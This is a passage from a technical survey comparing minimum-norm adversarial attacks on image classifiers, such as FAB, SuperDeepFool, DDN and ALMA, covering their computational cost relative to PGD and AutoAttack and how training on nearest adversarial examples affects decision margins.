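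SuperDeepFool comes closer than DeepFool to meeting the second condition but does not fully meet it. Its average cosine was 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10. If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.72 would make a perturbation 39% longer than necessary. SuperDeepFool's perturbations were still among the smallest. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its median perturbation size was 0.65, compared with 0.68 for ALMA and 0.73 for DDN, each with 100 iterations. On the network trained on DDN examples, ALMA did slightly better, with a median of 0.71 compared with 0.73 for SuperDeepFool after a line search.

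The attack is designed for untargeted use in L2. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried a targeted version. It succeeded on 98.2% of images, and they could not explain why it failed on the rest.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein came earlier than SuperDeepFool and corrects the direction more gradually. Like DeepFool, it picks the class with the nearest linearised boundary. It then computes two points on that plane: the one closest to the current image $x_i$ and the one closest to the original image $x$. Writing $P$ for the projection onto the plane, the next image is a weighted average of the two:

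$$x_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,P(x), \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{d(x_i)}{d(x_i) + d(x)},\ \alpha_{\max}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the plane. If the current image is 0.03 from the plane and the original is 0.32 from it, $\alpha$ is about 0.09. The update would be much like DeepFool's with $\alpha = 0$ and nearly the same as SuperDeepFool's projection with $\alpha = 1$. FAB stays close to DeepFool's update because Croce and Hein cap $\alpha$ at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at 0.05 on a reduced ImageNet. The plane is accurate only near $x_i$, and $P(x)$ may be far from there.

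FAB's projection also respects the pixel limits, while DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. If the second pixel in the earlier linear example, with rates 3 and 4, has a value of 0.2, it can fall by only 0.2 instead of the required 0.32. Clipping gives $(-0.24, -0.2)$, which leaves the true class ahead by 0.48. FAB's projection lowers the first pixel further to compensate, giving $(-0.4, -0.2)$, which lies exactly on the boundary. For L1, L2 and L-infinity, computing this projection takes about as long as sorting the pixels.

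Three more steps complete the attack:

- **Extrapolation.** FAB goes slightly past the plane, by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30% on the reduced ImageNet, to cross the boundary sooner.
- **Backward step.** Whenever it finds a misclassified image, it records it and then moves 10% of the way back to the original before continuing.
- **Final search.** At the end, it interpolates three times between the original and the best image found, to land closer to the boundary.

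In the two-pixel example, the first four misclassified images that FAB finds are at distances of 0.412, 0.347, 0.340 and 0.334 from the original. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified image it finds, while FAB continues along the boundary towards the minimum at 0.321. FAB can also restart from random points at half the distance of the best perturbation so far.

FAB divides logit gaps by their own gradients, so multiplying all logits by a constant has no effect on it. Croce and Hein show how much this can matter on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss function. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the network's robust accuracy was 90.2% under standard PGD. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, its accuracy under PGD was between 2.5% and 12.9%, depending on the step size. Under FAB, it was 0.3% without rescaling.

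FAB needs the gradient of every logit with respect to the pixels to find the nearest boundary, so each iteration takes 10 gradients on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The memory needed to hold them grows in proportion. In the comparisons of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, 1,000 iterations of FAB on MNIST count as 10,000 gradients. DeepFool also computes a gradient for every class in each iteration, but it stops after a few iterations.

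Croce and Hein's solution is a targeted version that chooses one rival class in advance and computes only the gradient of the difference between that class's score and the true class's score, so the computation per iteration no longer depends on the number of classes. The attack runs once for each of the most likely rivals, and any misclassification counts as a success. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, robust accuracy was almost always lower under this version than under the original, perhaps because it explores boundaries that look distant at first. On MNIST, the original was almost always the stronger attack.

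### Boundary projection

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduced boundary projection, an attack designed for very short runs, partly so that it could be used in adversarial training. The design responds to a problem with the Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN, which cross back and forth over the boundary for many iterations. Boundary projection first reaches the misclassified side quickly, with little regard for distance from the original input, and then reduces that distance while trying to stay misclassified.

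In the first stage, the attack takes steps along the normalised gradient of the loss, and the steps grow longer until the prediction changes. On ImageNet this takes three iterations on average in a run of 20. Each later iteration depends on the current prediction:

- If the image is misclassified, the attack sets a target distance slightly below the current one. It then moves at right angles to the gradient, which leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation, until it reaches the target.
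- If the image is correctly classified, the attack sets a target slightly above the current distance and moves along the gradient until it reaches it.

The changes in target distance shrink as the attack runs. Suppose a misclassified image has a perturbation of length 1, with a component of length 0.6 parallel to the gradient and one of length 0.8 at right angles to it. To reach a distance of 0.9, the attack keeps the parallel component and shortens the other to $\sqrt{0.9^2 - 0.6^2} \approx 0.67$. It can repeat this until only the parallel component is left, at which point the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary.

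Moving at right angles to the gradient keeps the loss constant, so an image that is well past the boundary stays well past it. With a linear classifier, the update as printed would never correct the first stage's overshoot. The perturbation is already parallel to the gradient after that stage, so if the boundary is 0.4 away and the first stage stops at 0.6, the attack stays at 0.6. In a deep network the boundary curves, so these steps often cross it and the attack can adjust.

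Zhang and colleagues compared the attack with DDN, requiring the output to be a valid 8-bit image. The table gives average L2 distances for successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 99%.

| Dataset | DDN, 20 steps | Boundary projection, 20 steps | DDN, 100 steps | Boundary projection, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 (82%) | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.49 (97%) | 0.21 | 0.30 (97%) |
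| ImageNet | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Zhang and colleagues ran DDN with its default settings, which can't bring the radius below about 0.40 in 20 steps, so the large differences at 20 steps are weaker evidence about geometry than they seem. At 100 steps, boundary projection keeps a clear lead on ImageNet, while DDN is better on CIFAR-10.

Rounding explains part of the ImageNet result. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the image only at the end of a 20-step run, the average distance was 1.44. Rounding at every iteration reduced it to 0.41, because later steps could compensate for the rounding errors. Adjusting the length of each step for the expected rounding brought it to 0.35.

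### The Brendel-Bethge attack

The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, usually called the Brendel-Bethge attack, starts on the other side of the boundary, from a distant image that the model assigns to another class, such as the closest one in the dataset. It uses a binary search to find the boundary between that image and the original, then follows the boundary inwards. Each step minimises the distance to the original while keeping the pixels valid, staying within a small trust region, and placing the new image on the plane that approximates the local boundary. (The printed constraint for the plane seems to lack a minus sign, because the step has to cancel the remaining lead rather than double it.) The idea comes from the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which works similarly but uses only the model's predictions. Staying near the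 boundary helps because gradients tend to be more reliable there than around the original image, where a defence may have flattened them. On Madry and colleagues' MNIST model, the attack's median L2 distance was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini-Wagner, while on their CIFAR-10 model all three were between 0.72 and 0.75. The main setting is the size of the trust region, and making it 100 times larger or smaller than the best value changed the results by less than 15%.

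### When the flat approximation fails

All five attacks treat the boundary as flat, but over different distances. DeepFool relies on a flat approximation over the whole distance from the current image to the boundary, which is usually longest on the first step. SuperDeepFool needs the boundary to be nearly flat between DeepFool's endpoint and the boundary point closest to the original image. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues justify this assumption with earlier findings that the boundaries of modern networks have little curvature, on average, near the data. FAB, boundary projection and Brendel-Bethge need flatness only over a short step, because they limit how far they move before computing a new gradient.

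The boundary also has to be smooth. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their boundaries are made of flat pieces that meet at corners. If a corner of the misclassified region points towards the image, the corner can be the nearest point even though the perturbation is perpendicular to neither piece. An attack that requires the perturbation to be perpendicular to the boundary will miss that point.

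The results of Croce and Hein show where DeepFool's approximation does the most damage. The table gives average L2 norms over successful attacks.

| Model | DeepFool | FAB | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, trained on L-infinity attacks | 4.95 | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| MNIST, trained on L2 attacks | 3.10 | 2.24 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.28 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
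| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity attacks | 0.96 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.3 |

DeepFool performs very poorly on the MNIST model trained on L-infinity attacks. At an L2 radius of 2, the model's robust accuracy was 91.6% under DeepFool but 0.2% under FAB with 100 restarts. Croce and Hein attribute other attacks' difficulty with this model to gradient masking. DeepFool probably fails because a very small gradient makes it greatly overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, as in FMN, so a single step may land far inside another class and end the attack. FAB can also overestimate the distance, but its backward steps then move the image back toward the original.

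Adversarial training doesn't always make DeepFool worse. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is about 1.3 for all three models. On ImageNet, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's median was 3.4 times SuperDeepFool's on an undefended network but only 1.7 times on an adversarially trained one. This makes sense if training flattens the network. Curvature relative to the size of the gradient, which they also measured, averaged 74 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 4.3 for one trained on DDN examples. The robust model's margins are several times larger, so the flat approximation has to hold over a longer distance, but curvature falls by a larger factor than the margins grow.

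FAB can also miss the smallest perturbation. On the MNIST model trained on L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy under FAB at an L2 radius of 1.5 was 47.0% with a single start and 12.2% with 100, because the attack had often followed the boundary to a local minimum. On an MNIST model trained with interval bounds, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a median perturbation norm of 3.34 for FAB, 1.37 for SuperDeepFool and 1.26 for ALMA, which uses no geometric approximation of the boundary.

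A loose bound can also distort comparisons between models, because the error varies with the architecture. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. DeepFool's median estimate of the margin was more than twice as large with the layer (0.90) as without it (0.40), while SuperDeepFool's was only about 30% larger (0.21 and 0.16).

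## Computational cost compared with projected gradient descent

Whether a minimum-norm attack takes more or less computation than PGD depends on its purpose. An evaluator attacks a finished model once and wants the smallest possible perturbations, while someone training a model repeats the attack on every image in each epoch (a pass through the training data) and can often accept less precision.

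### Counting gradient passes

The computation an attack needs is usually measured in gradient passes, each of which is one forward and one backward run through the model. Rony and colleagues prefer counting passes to timing an attack, because the count doesn't depend on the hardware or on how well the code is optimised. Some papers count the forward and backward runs separately and call each one a query, so 2,000 queries are 1,000 gradient passes. PGD, DDN, FMN and ALMA all use one gradient pass per iteration.

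Passes are harder to count for other attacks. FAB, for example, needs one backward pass per class in each iteration. The count can also depend on the implementation. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner that compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough.

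### Measuring robustness with a fixed-budget attack

An evaluator can find a minimum norm with PGD by using a binary search over the radius. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.695 and the search covers radii from 0 to 2.56. Eight runs narrow the margin to an interval of width 0.01. If the attack always finds an adversarial example when one exists within the radius, it succeeds at 1.28, 0.96, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.70, and fails at 0.64, 0.68 and 0.69. With 100 steps for each failure and about ten for each success, the search takes about 350 gradient passes.

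Rony and colleagues compared this approach with minimum-norm attacks when they introduced ALMA. They used APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically, as the fixed-budget attack. For each dataset, the table gives the geometric mean of the median L2 norms for three models.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: passes | CIFAR-10: median | ImageNet: passes | ImageNet: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
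| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.40 | 7,200 | 0.57 |
| APGD with binary search | 5,300 | 0.38 | 6,100 | 0.34 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 0.38 | 1,000 | 0.35 |
| ALMA | 100 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.38 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 0.40 | 1,000 | 0.36 |
| FMN | 100 | 0.43 | 100 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 0.42 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| DDN | 100 | 0.43 | 100 | 0.51 |

On CIFAR-10, ALMA matched APGD's median perturbation norm with less than a fifth of the passes. DDN's median was 13% larger than APGD's, but it used about a fiftieth of the passes. Much of that gap comes from the undefended model, where the median was 0.11 for DDN and 0.09 for APGD. On the two adversarially trained models, DDN's median was only 6% to 7% larger. On ImageNet, it was about 50% larger.

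APGD could have used less computation in this comparison. Rony and colleagues used a targeted version, which attacks several rival classes in turn, and ran enough search steps to locate each margin to within 0.01. A less thorough search would take less computation, though it would probably give a looser bound.

Binary search can also overestimate the margin in a way that more passes may not fix. After a failed run, it tests only larger radii, even if the attack missed an adversarial example within the radius it had just tested. This may explain APGD's poor results on two MNIST models. On the one trained on L-infinity attacks, APGD's median norm was 3.36 after about 13,900 passes, while ALMA's was 1.55 after 1,000. On the one trained with interval bounds, APGD's median was 3.57 and DDN's was 0.97.

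### When one fixed-budget run is cheaper

Searching for the minimum norm is unnecessary if only one radius matters. For example, a training program that checks robustness after every epoch might run ten steps of PGD on a small validation set, which requires at most ten gradient passes per image. This is enough to compare checkpoints of the same model, as long as its gradients remain informative.

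A careful test at one radius takes much more computation. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the previous one, so the number of queries rises with the model's robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues list an average of 195 queries per image for a CIFAR-10 model with 0% robust accuracy in L2, and 7,566 for a model with 77.1%. These two figures imply that an image that survives all four attacks takes nearly 10,000 queries.

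The smallest minimum-norm ensemble that Scionis and colleagues designed uses 4,000 queries per image. As a rough rule, AutoAttack uses fewer than that at a single radius if the model's robust accuracy there is below about 40%. To produce a full curve of robust accuracy against radius, AutoAttack has to run again at every radius. Nine runs at radii where accuracy falls evenly from 90% to 10% would use around 45,000 queries per image, compared with 12,000 for the largest ensemble.

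### Attacks compared at equal budgets

The ALMA comparison is several years old and covers only a few models. Cinà and colleagues later tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. They allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image and kept the smallest adversarial perturbation it found. For fixed-budget attacks, the 2,000 queries included the search over radii.

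To compare attacks over the whole robustness curve, Cinà and colleagues define an optimality index:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A^{\star}}$$

Here $\rho(0)$ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and $A$ is the area under the robustness curve that the attack produces. $A^{\star}$ is the area under a reference curve that uses the smallest perturbation any tested attack found for each image. Both areas extend only to radius $\epsilon_0$, where the reference curve reaches zero. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, or 100%.

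The five inputs with margins of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 give a reference area of 0.56 if the attacks together find every margin exactly. An attack that finds 0.55 instead of 0.4 for the third input has an area of 0.59. Its score is

$$\frac{1.2 - 0.59}{1.2 - 0.56} \approx 0.95$$

The index is relative to the pool of attacks, which may all have missed the true minimum. Suppose the 0.8 was only an upper bound, and someone adds an attack that finds an error at 0.6. The reference area falls to 0.52 and the old attack's score drops to 0.90, although its results haven't changed. A score of 95% therefore doesn't mean that an attack is within 5% of the true minimum, and scores from different pools aren't comparable.

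The table gives average results for some of the L2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Optimality (%) | Forward / backward runs | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9 | 998 / 998 | 278 |
| APGD with a search over radii | 92.9 | 775 / 755 | 709 |
| PDGD | 91.7 | 994 / 994 | 280 |
| FMN | 90.8 | 998 / 998 | 275 |
| DeepFool | 40.6 | 256 / 255 | 21 |

APGD, a fixed-budget attack, tied with DDN, so this kind of attack can be competitive at measuring minimum norms with fewer than 1,000 gradient passes. APGD still took two and a half times as long as DDN, despite using fewer passes. The search is awkward to run in batches because each image soon needs a different radius, and Cinà and colleagues found only one library, AdvLib, whose fixed-budget attacks supported such batches. DeepFool was by far the fastest attack in the table, but its low score makes it a poor choice for measuring robustness.

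DDN also ranked first in L2 on ImageNet. In L-infinity, however, fixed-budget attacks did better on CIFAR-10, where APGD scored 97.5% and PDPGD 90.8%. In L1, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10, with 93.2% against APGD's 90.9%, while APGD was slightly ahead on ImageNet but took three times as long.

Differences between implementations of the same attack can be much larger than differences between attacks. In L1, APGD's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% with the original code to about 26% with the version in the ART library. ART restarts the attack five times at each radius by default, so the attack ran out of queries before trying smaller radii. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) also warn about such differences in *Evaluating the Evaluators* and advise users to check an implementation before relying on it.

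### Ensembles with a fixed query budget

Different attacks fail on different images, so a combination can give a tighter bound than one long run. Scionis and colleagues built such combinations from a pool of minimum-norm attacks, which could be restarted from random points or aimed at particular classes. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever run, or extension of a run, raises average optimality most per query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image (2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 gradient passes).

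They also added a minimum-norm version of APGD to the pool. It adjusts its radius during the run, much as FMN does, so one run replaces the separate runs at different radii. The step size changes in proportion to the radius, and at set checkpoints the attack can halve the step size and restart from its best example.

The smallest L2 ensemble divides its 4,000 queries as follows:

| Attack | First run | Random restarts |
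|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | – |
| PDGD | 400 | 1,000 |
| Minimum-norm APGD, logit-based loss | 400 | 700 |
| Minimum-norm APGD, cross-entropy loss | 500 | – |

DDN was in the pool, but the algorithm didn't select it for any of the three L2 ensembles. This is consistent with its first place in AttackBench, because an ensemble needs attacks that improve on one another's results. DDN may find similar perturbations to ALMA or PDGD, so adding it would help little. Also, PDGD and APGD have random restarts in this pool, but DDN doesn't.

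Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. AutoAttack gives no minimum norms, so they ran it at ten radii per model and joined the points with straight lines to get a curve. The table shows the number of test models, out of 13, on which the ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Standard radius, 12,000 queries |
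|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| L-infinity | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The case for the ensembles is strongest in L2. At the standard radius, the largest ensemble lowered measured robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average. On one ImageNet model, measured robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack, 16.8% under the ensembles with 4,000 queries, and 15.5% with 12,000. AutoAttack used only about 2,200 queries on that model but noticeably overestimated its robustness.

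In L-infinity, AutoAttack is still the better choice for testing at the standard radius, though its average advantage over the largest ensemble was only 0.2 points. The whole-curve comparison may slightly favour the ensembles, because joining ten points with straight lines can overstate the area under AutoAttack's curve. The ensembles also use only gradient-based attacks, whereas AutoAttack includes one that doesn't need gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that their method may therefore misjudge defences that hide gradients.

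### Generating training examples

Ordinary training requires one gradient pass per image in each epoch, for the weight update. Adversarial training with $K$ attack steps requires $K+1$, because each attack step adds a pass.

When Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on DDN examples, they first trained it on clean images for 200 epochs. They then continued for 30 epochs with 100 DDN steps per image. The total is

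$$200 + 30 \times (100 + 1) = 3{,}230$$

gradient passes per image. For comparison, suppose someone trains with seven-step PGD for all 200 epochs. This costs $200 \times (7+1) = 1{,}600$ passes, or about half as much.

Most of the difference between an affordable DDN recipe and an unaffordable one comes from the clean epochs, as the following totals show:

| Training recipe | Gradient passes per image |
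|---|---|
| 200 clean epochs | 200 |
| 200 clean epochs, then 30 with seven-step PGD | 440 |
| 200 epochs with seven-step PGD | 1,600 |
| 200 clean epochs, then 30 with 100-step DDN | 3,230 |
| 200 epochs with 100-step DDN | 20,200 |
| 200 clean epochs, then 30 with full Carlini-Wagner | about 1,080,000 |

The Carlini-Wagner total assumes 36,009 gradients per image, the CIFAR-10 average from the earlier comparison with DDN. DDN cuts that total by a factor of more than 300, which makes minimum-norm training possible. But an epoch with 100-step DDN still requires over 12 times as much computation as one with seven-step PGD. Starting from a trained model obscures this difference, and PGD training could start from the same model for 440 passes in total. These totals don't show whether the resulting model would be as robust as one trained with PGD for 200 epochs.

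The number of steps affects the amount of computation more than the type of attack does. With the same 200 clean epochs and 30 adversarial epochs, DDN with 45 steps would need slightly fewer passes than the 1,600 in the PGD recipe. PGD needs few steps partly because its task is easier. Any perturbation within the radius that raises the loss is of some use for training, even if it isn't the worst one, whereas a minimum-norm attack has to find the decision boundary before it can reduce the distance.

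### Single-step and "free" training

Adversarial training takes the least computation when it uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full radius in one step. Each epoch takes two gradient passes per image, so 200 epochs take 400.

"Free" adversarial training avoids a separate gradient pass for the perturbation by updating the weights and the pixels from the same backpropagation pass. It repeats each batch several times, carrying the perturbation forward. With eight repeats per batch and 25 epochs, it makes 200 passes per image, the same as 200 epochs of ordinary training.

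Both methods can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which a model becomes robust to the training attack but loses robustness to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reproduced this with FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights more often. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so the model was in effect training on harmless noise. Even testing with three-step PGD did not reveal the problem, because robust accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

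*SORA* (2026) groups many of the remedies researchers have tried into random starting points, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting perturbations taken from earlier epochs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the collapse to a few training examples on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. These examples appear before the collapse, and penalizing them prevented it with little extra computation.

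Pan instead keeps a running average of the weights and returns to it whenever robustness on validation images drops sharply. This isn't enough for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually collapses too. Pan combines the resets with a single-step method that also keeps the model's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. The resets reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to none, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% with them. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the method scored 0.25 points higher than a multi-step reference with roughly half the computation. The lead is small, and Pan took the reference result from an earlier benchmark instead of rerunning it. Still, single-step training now seems able to compete with multi-step training if collapse is prevented.

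### Savings that a minimum-norm search can borrow

PGD can stop at the first misclassification when it tests a single radius, but a minimum-norm attack can't, because that example may be much farther from the original input than necessary. VFGA, an L0 attack that does stop early, is an example of the risk. It needed only 18 backward runs per image on CIFAR-10 and succeeded on 94.4% of images, but its success rate fell to 63.6% on ImageNet.

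A safer rule would be to stop when the distance has almost stopped improving. In the earlier run of DDN on a flat boundary, the steps after the 33rd only added precision that a training example doesn't need. Scionis and colleagues also limit some attacks in their ensembles to 100 or 200 queries, because longer runs rarely improve the result.

The training cap could also help reduce computation. Rony and colleagues shorten any DDN perturbation longer than 1 to that length before training on it, so time spent searching at larger radii is partly wasted. If the attack instead held its radius at the cap, DDN would behave much like PGD on the surface of a ball for images with margins beyond the cap, and could use a similarly small number of steps.

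A trainer can warm-start the attack by saving its result for each image and starting from that result in the next epoch. Some single-step methods already do this, including FGSM-MEP, which builds each starting perturbation from those of preceding epochs (*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, 2026).

DDN could save the radius, the perturbation or both from one epoch to the next. The radius is a single number per image. Suppose an image's margin has grown from 0.50 to 0.52 since the last epoch. If the boundary is flat, DDN needs one step to land just past it when the radius starts at 0.50, and over a dozen steps when the radius starts at 1. Saving the perturbations for CIFAR-10 would take about 600 megabytes at 32-bit precision. The trainer would also have to shift or flip each perturbation whenever data augmentation shifts or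 flips the image.

A saved direction could also keep the search near the same part of the boundary in every epoch and miss a closer part elsewhere. The smallest L2 ensemble of Scionis and colleagues uses 1,700 of its 4,000 queries on random restarts, which suggests that trying new directions is often worthwhile. Saving only the radius avoids this problem, but the attack then has to find the direction again.

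In the ALMA comparison, increasing DDN from 100 to 1,000 steps reduced its median perturbation norm on CIFAR-10 by only about 2%. For training, it matters more how far the number of steps can drop below 100. The recipe of Rony and colleagues would need 1,130 passes per image with 30 steps and 830 with 20. Such short runs depend heavily on the starting radius, so fewer steps and warm starts work best together.

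A search with only one or two steps would depend on very few gradients, as FGSM does, and might fail in the same way. DDN would give some warning, because it checks the model's prediction at every step. If the gradients stopped pointing towards errors, the attack would suddenly find adversarial examples within the cap for far fewer images. A real gain in robustness would look similar, so the trainer would need to run a longer attack on some validation images to tell the two apart.

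## Why training on the nearest adversarial example can widen the margin

A training step on an adversarial example changes the weights to lower the loss at that point. If the example is the nearest point on the decision boundary, this moves the boundary away from the original image and widens the margin. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which is based on this idea. The method aims to increase the average margin, whereas standard adversarial training reduces the worst loss within one radius.

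If $d_\theta(x)$ is the margin of image $x$ under weights $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\left(0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i)\right) + \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} J(x_j, y_j, \theta)$$

where $S^+$ contains the images that the model classifies correctly and $S^-$ those it gets wrong. Misclassified images have no margin to increase, so they contribute an ordinary classification loss. The threshold $d_{\max}$ stops the method from working on images that are already far from the boundary. With $d_{\max} = 1$, the five images with margins of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 contribute 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. A support vector machine, the classic large-margin classifier, maximises the smallest margin in the training set instead of the average.

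Gradient descent on this objective requires the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. This is harder to find than the gradient for fixed-budget training because the set of misclassified images changes with the weights, while the ball of allowed perturbations stays fixed.

### The gradient of the margin

Let $\ell(\delta, \theta) = -L(x+\delta)$ be the lead of the true class with its sign reversed, so it is positive where the model is wrong. Suppose that $\ell$ is smooth and that there is only one smallest adversarial perturbation, $\delta^\star$. As the weights change, $\delta^\star$ moves, but it always ends on the boundary, so $\ell(\delta^\star(\theta), \theta) = 0$ for all $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives

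$$\nabla_\delta \ell \cdot \frac{d\delta^\star}{d\theta} + \nabla_\theta \ell = 0$$

In L2, $\delta^\star$ is also perpendicular to the boundary, so it has the same direction as $\nabla_\delta \ell$. The rate at which its length changes is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta = \frac{\delta^\star}{\|\delta^\star\|_2} \cdot \frac{d\delta^\star}{d\theta} = \frac{\nabla_\delta \ell}{\|\nabla_\delta \ell\|_2} \cdot \frac{d\delta^\star}{d\theta} = -\frac{1}{\|\nabla_\delta \ell\|_2}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\delta^\star, \theta)$$

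The margin grows fastest in the direction that lowers the loss fastest at $\delta^\star$. How far the boundary moves depends on how steep the loss is there. In the two-pixel example, the lead is 2, the slope is 5 and the margin is 0.4. Adding 0.1 to the true class's score lowers $\ell$ by 0.1 everywhere, so the formula gives an increase in the margin of 0.1/5 = 0.02. This matches the new margin, 2.1/5 = 0.42.

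The formula for the margin's gradient in *MMA Training* is missing a minus sign, as a one-pixel example shows. If the loss is $\ell = \delta - \theta$ with a positive $\theta$, the model makes an error once $\delta$ reaches $\theta$, so the margin is $\theta$ and its gradient is $+1$. The printed formula gives $-1$, because it multiplies $\nabla_\theta \ell$, which is $-1$, by a positive factor of 1. Ding and colleagues drop the sign in the last step of the proof, when they solve for the Lagrange multiplier. The error doesn't affect the method, because they correctly say that raising the margin requires gradient descent on the loss.

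Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the gradient with the correct sign and extend it to other norms:

$$\nabla_\theta d_\theta = \frac{\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta^\star)}{\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta^\star)\|_q}$$

As in FMN's distance estimate, $q$ is the dual norm, so an L-infinity margin uses the L1 norm of the gradient. This case needs its own proof because the L-infinity norm isn't differentiable everywhere.

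Many networks are piecewise linear and therefore not smooth, so Ding and colleagues use another argument for them. Within a ball around the input whose radius equals the current margin, the maximum of $\ell$ is zero. If an update lowers that maximum below zero, the ball contains no errors, so the margin must have grown.

### What can go wrong for a single image

The result requires the boundary to have a unique point nearest the image. Suppose the boundary is 0.5 from the image on two opposite sides. A training step on the adversarial example on one side might move the boundary there out to 0.6 and bring the opposite side in to 0.45. The loss on that example would fall, but the margin would shrink from 0.5 to 0.45.

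The attack also has to find the nearest point. If it stops at a part of the boundary 0.8 away while another part is only 0.5 away, training moves the farther part and may leave the margin unchanged. Xu and colleagues point out that their formula still holds at a point that is only locally nearest, but it then describes how that part of the boundary moves. The globally nearest point can also jump as the weights change, and the derivative may not exist at such a jump.

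The gradient predicts only the effect of a small step. If the margin is $\theta - \theta^2$ and $\theta$ starts at 0.2, a step of 0.1 raises the margin from 0.16 to 0.21, while a step of 0.7 in the same direction lowers it to 0.09. The theorem in *MMA Training* therefore guarantees an increase only for "a proper step size", and gives no rule for choosing one.

### How fixed-budget training affects the margin

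The same analysis applies to training with PGD at a fixed radius $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ equals an image's margin, the highest-loss point within $\epsilon$ is the nearest adversarial example, so both methods train on the same point. For other images, Ding and colleagues show that lowering the highest loss within $\epsilon$ raises a bound on the margin, and that the type of bound depends on whether $\epsilon$ is larger or smaller than the margin.

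Consider an image with a margin of 0.1 and a training radius of 0.5. For simplicity, let $\ell$ depend on only one pixel. The table shows two possible updates that reduce the loss at 0.5 by the same amount.

| | $\ell(\delta)$ | Loss at 0.5 | Distance at which $\ell$ reaches 0.4 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $\delta - 0.1$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| First update | $\delta - 0.2$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
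| Second update | $\tfrac{2}{3}(\delta - 0.05)$ | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The distance at which $\ell$ reaches 0.4 is an upper bound on the margin, because the loss has to pass zero first. Both updates raise this bound, but the second halves the margin. Fixed-budget training therefore does not guarantee that the margin will grow when $\epsilon$ is larger than the margin.

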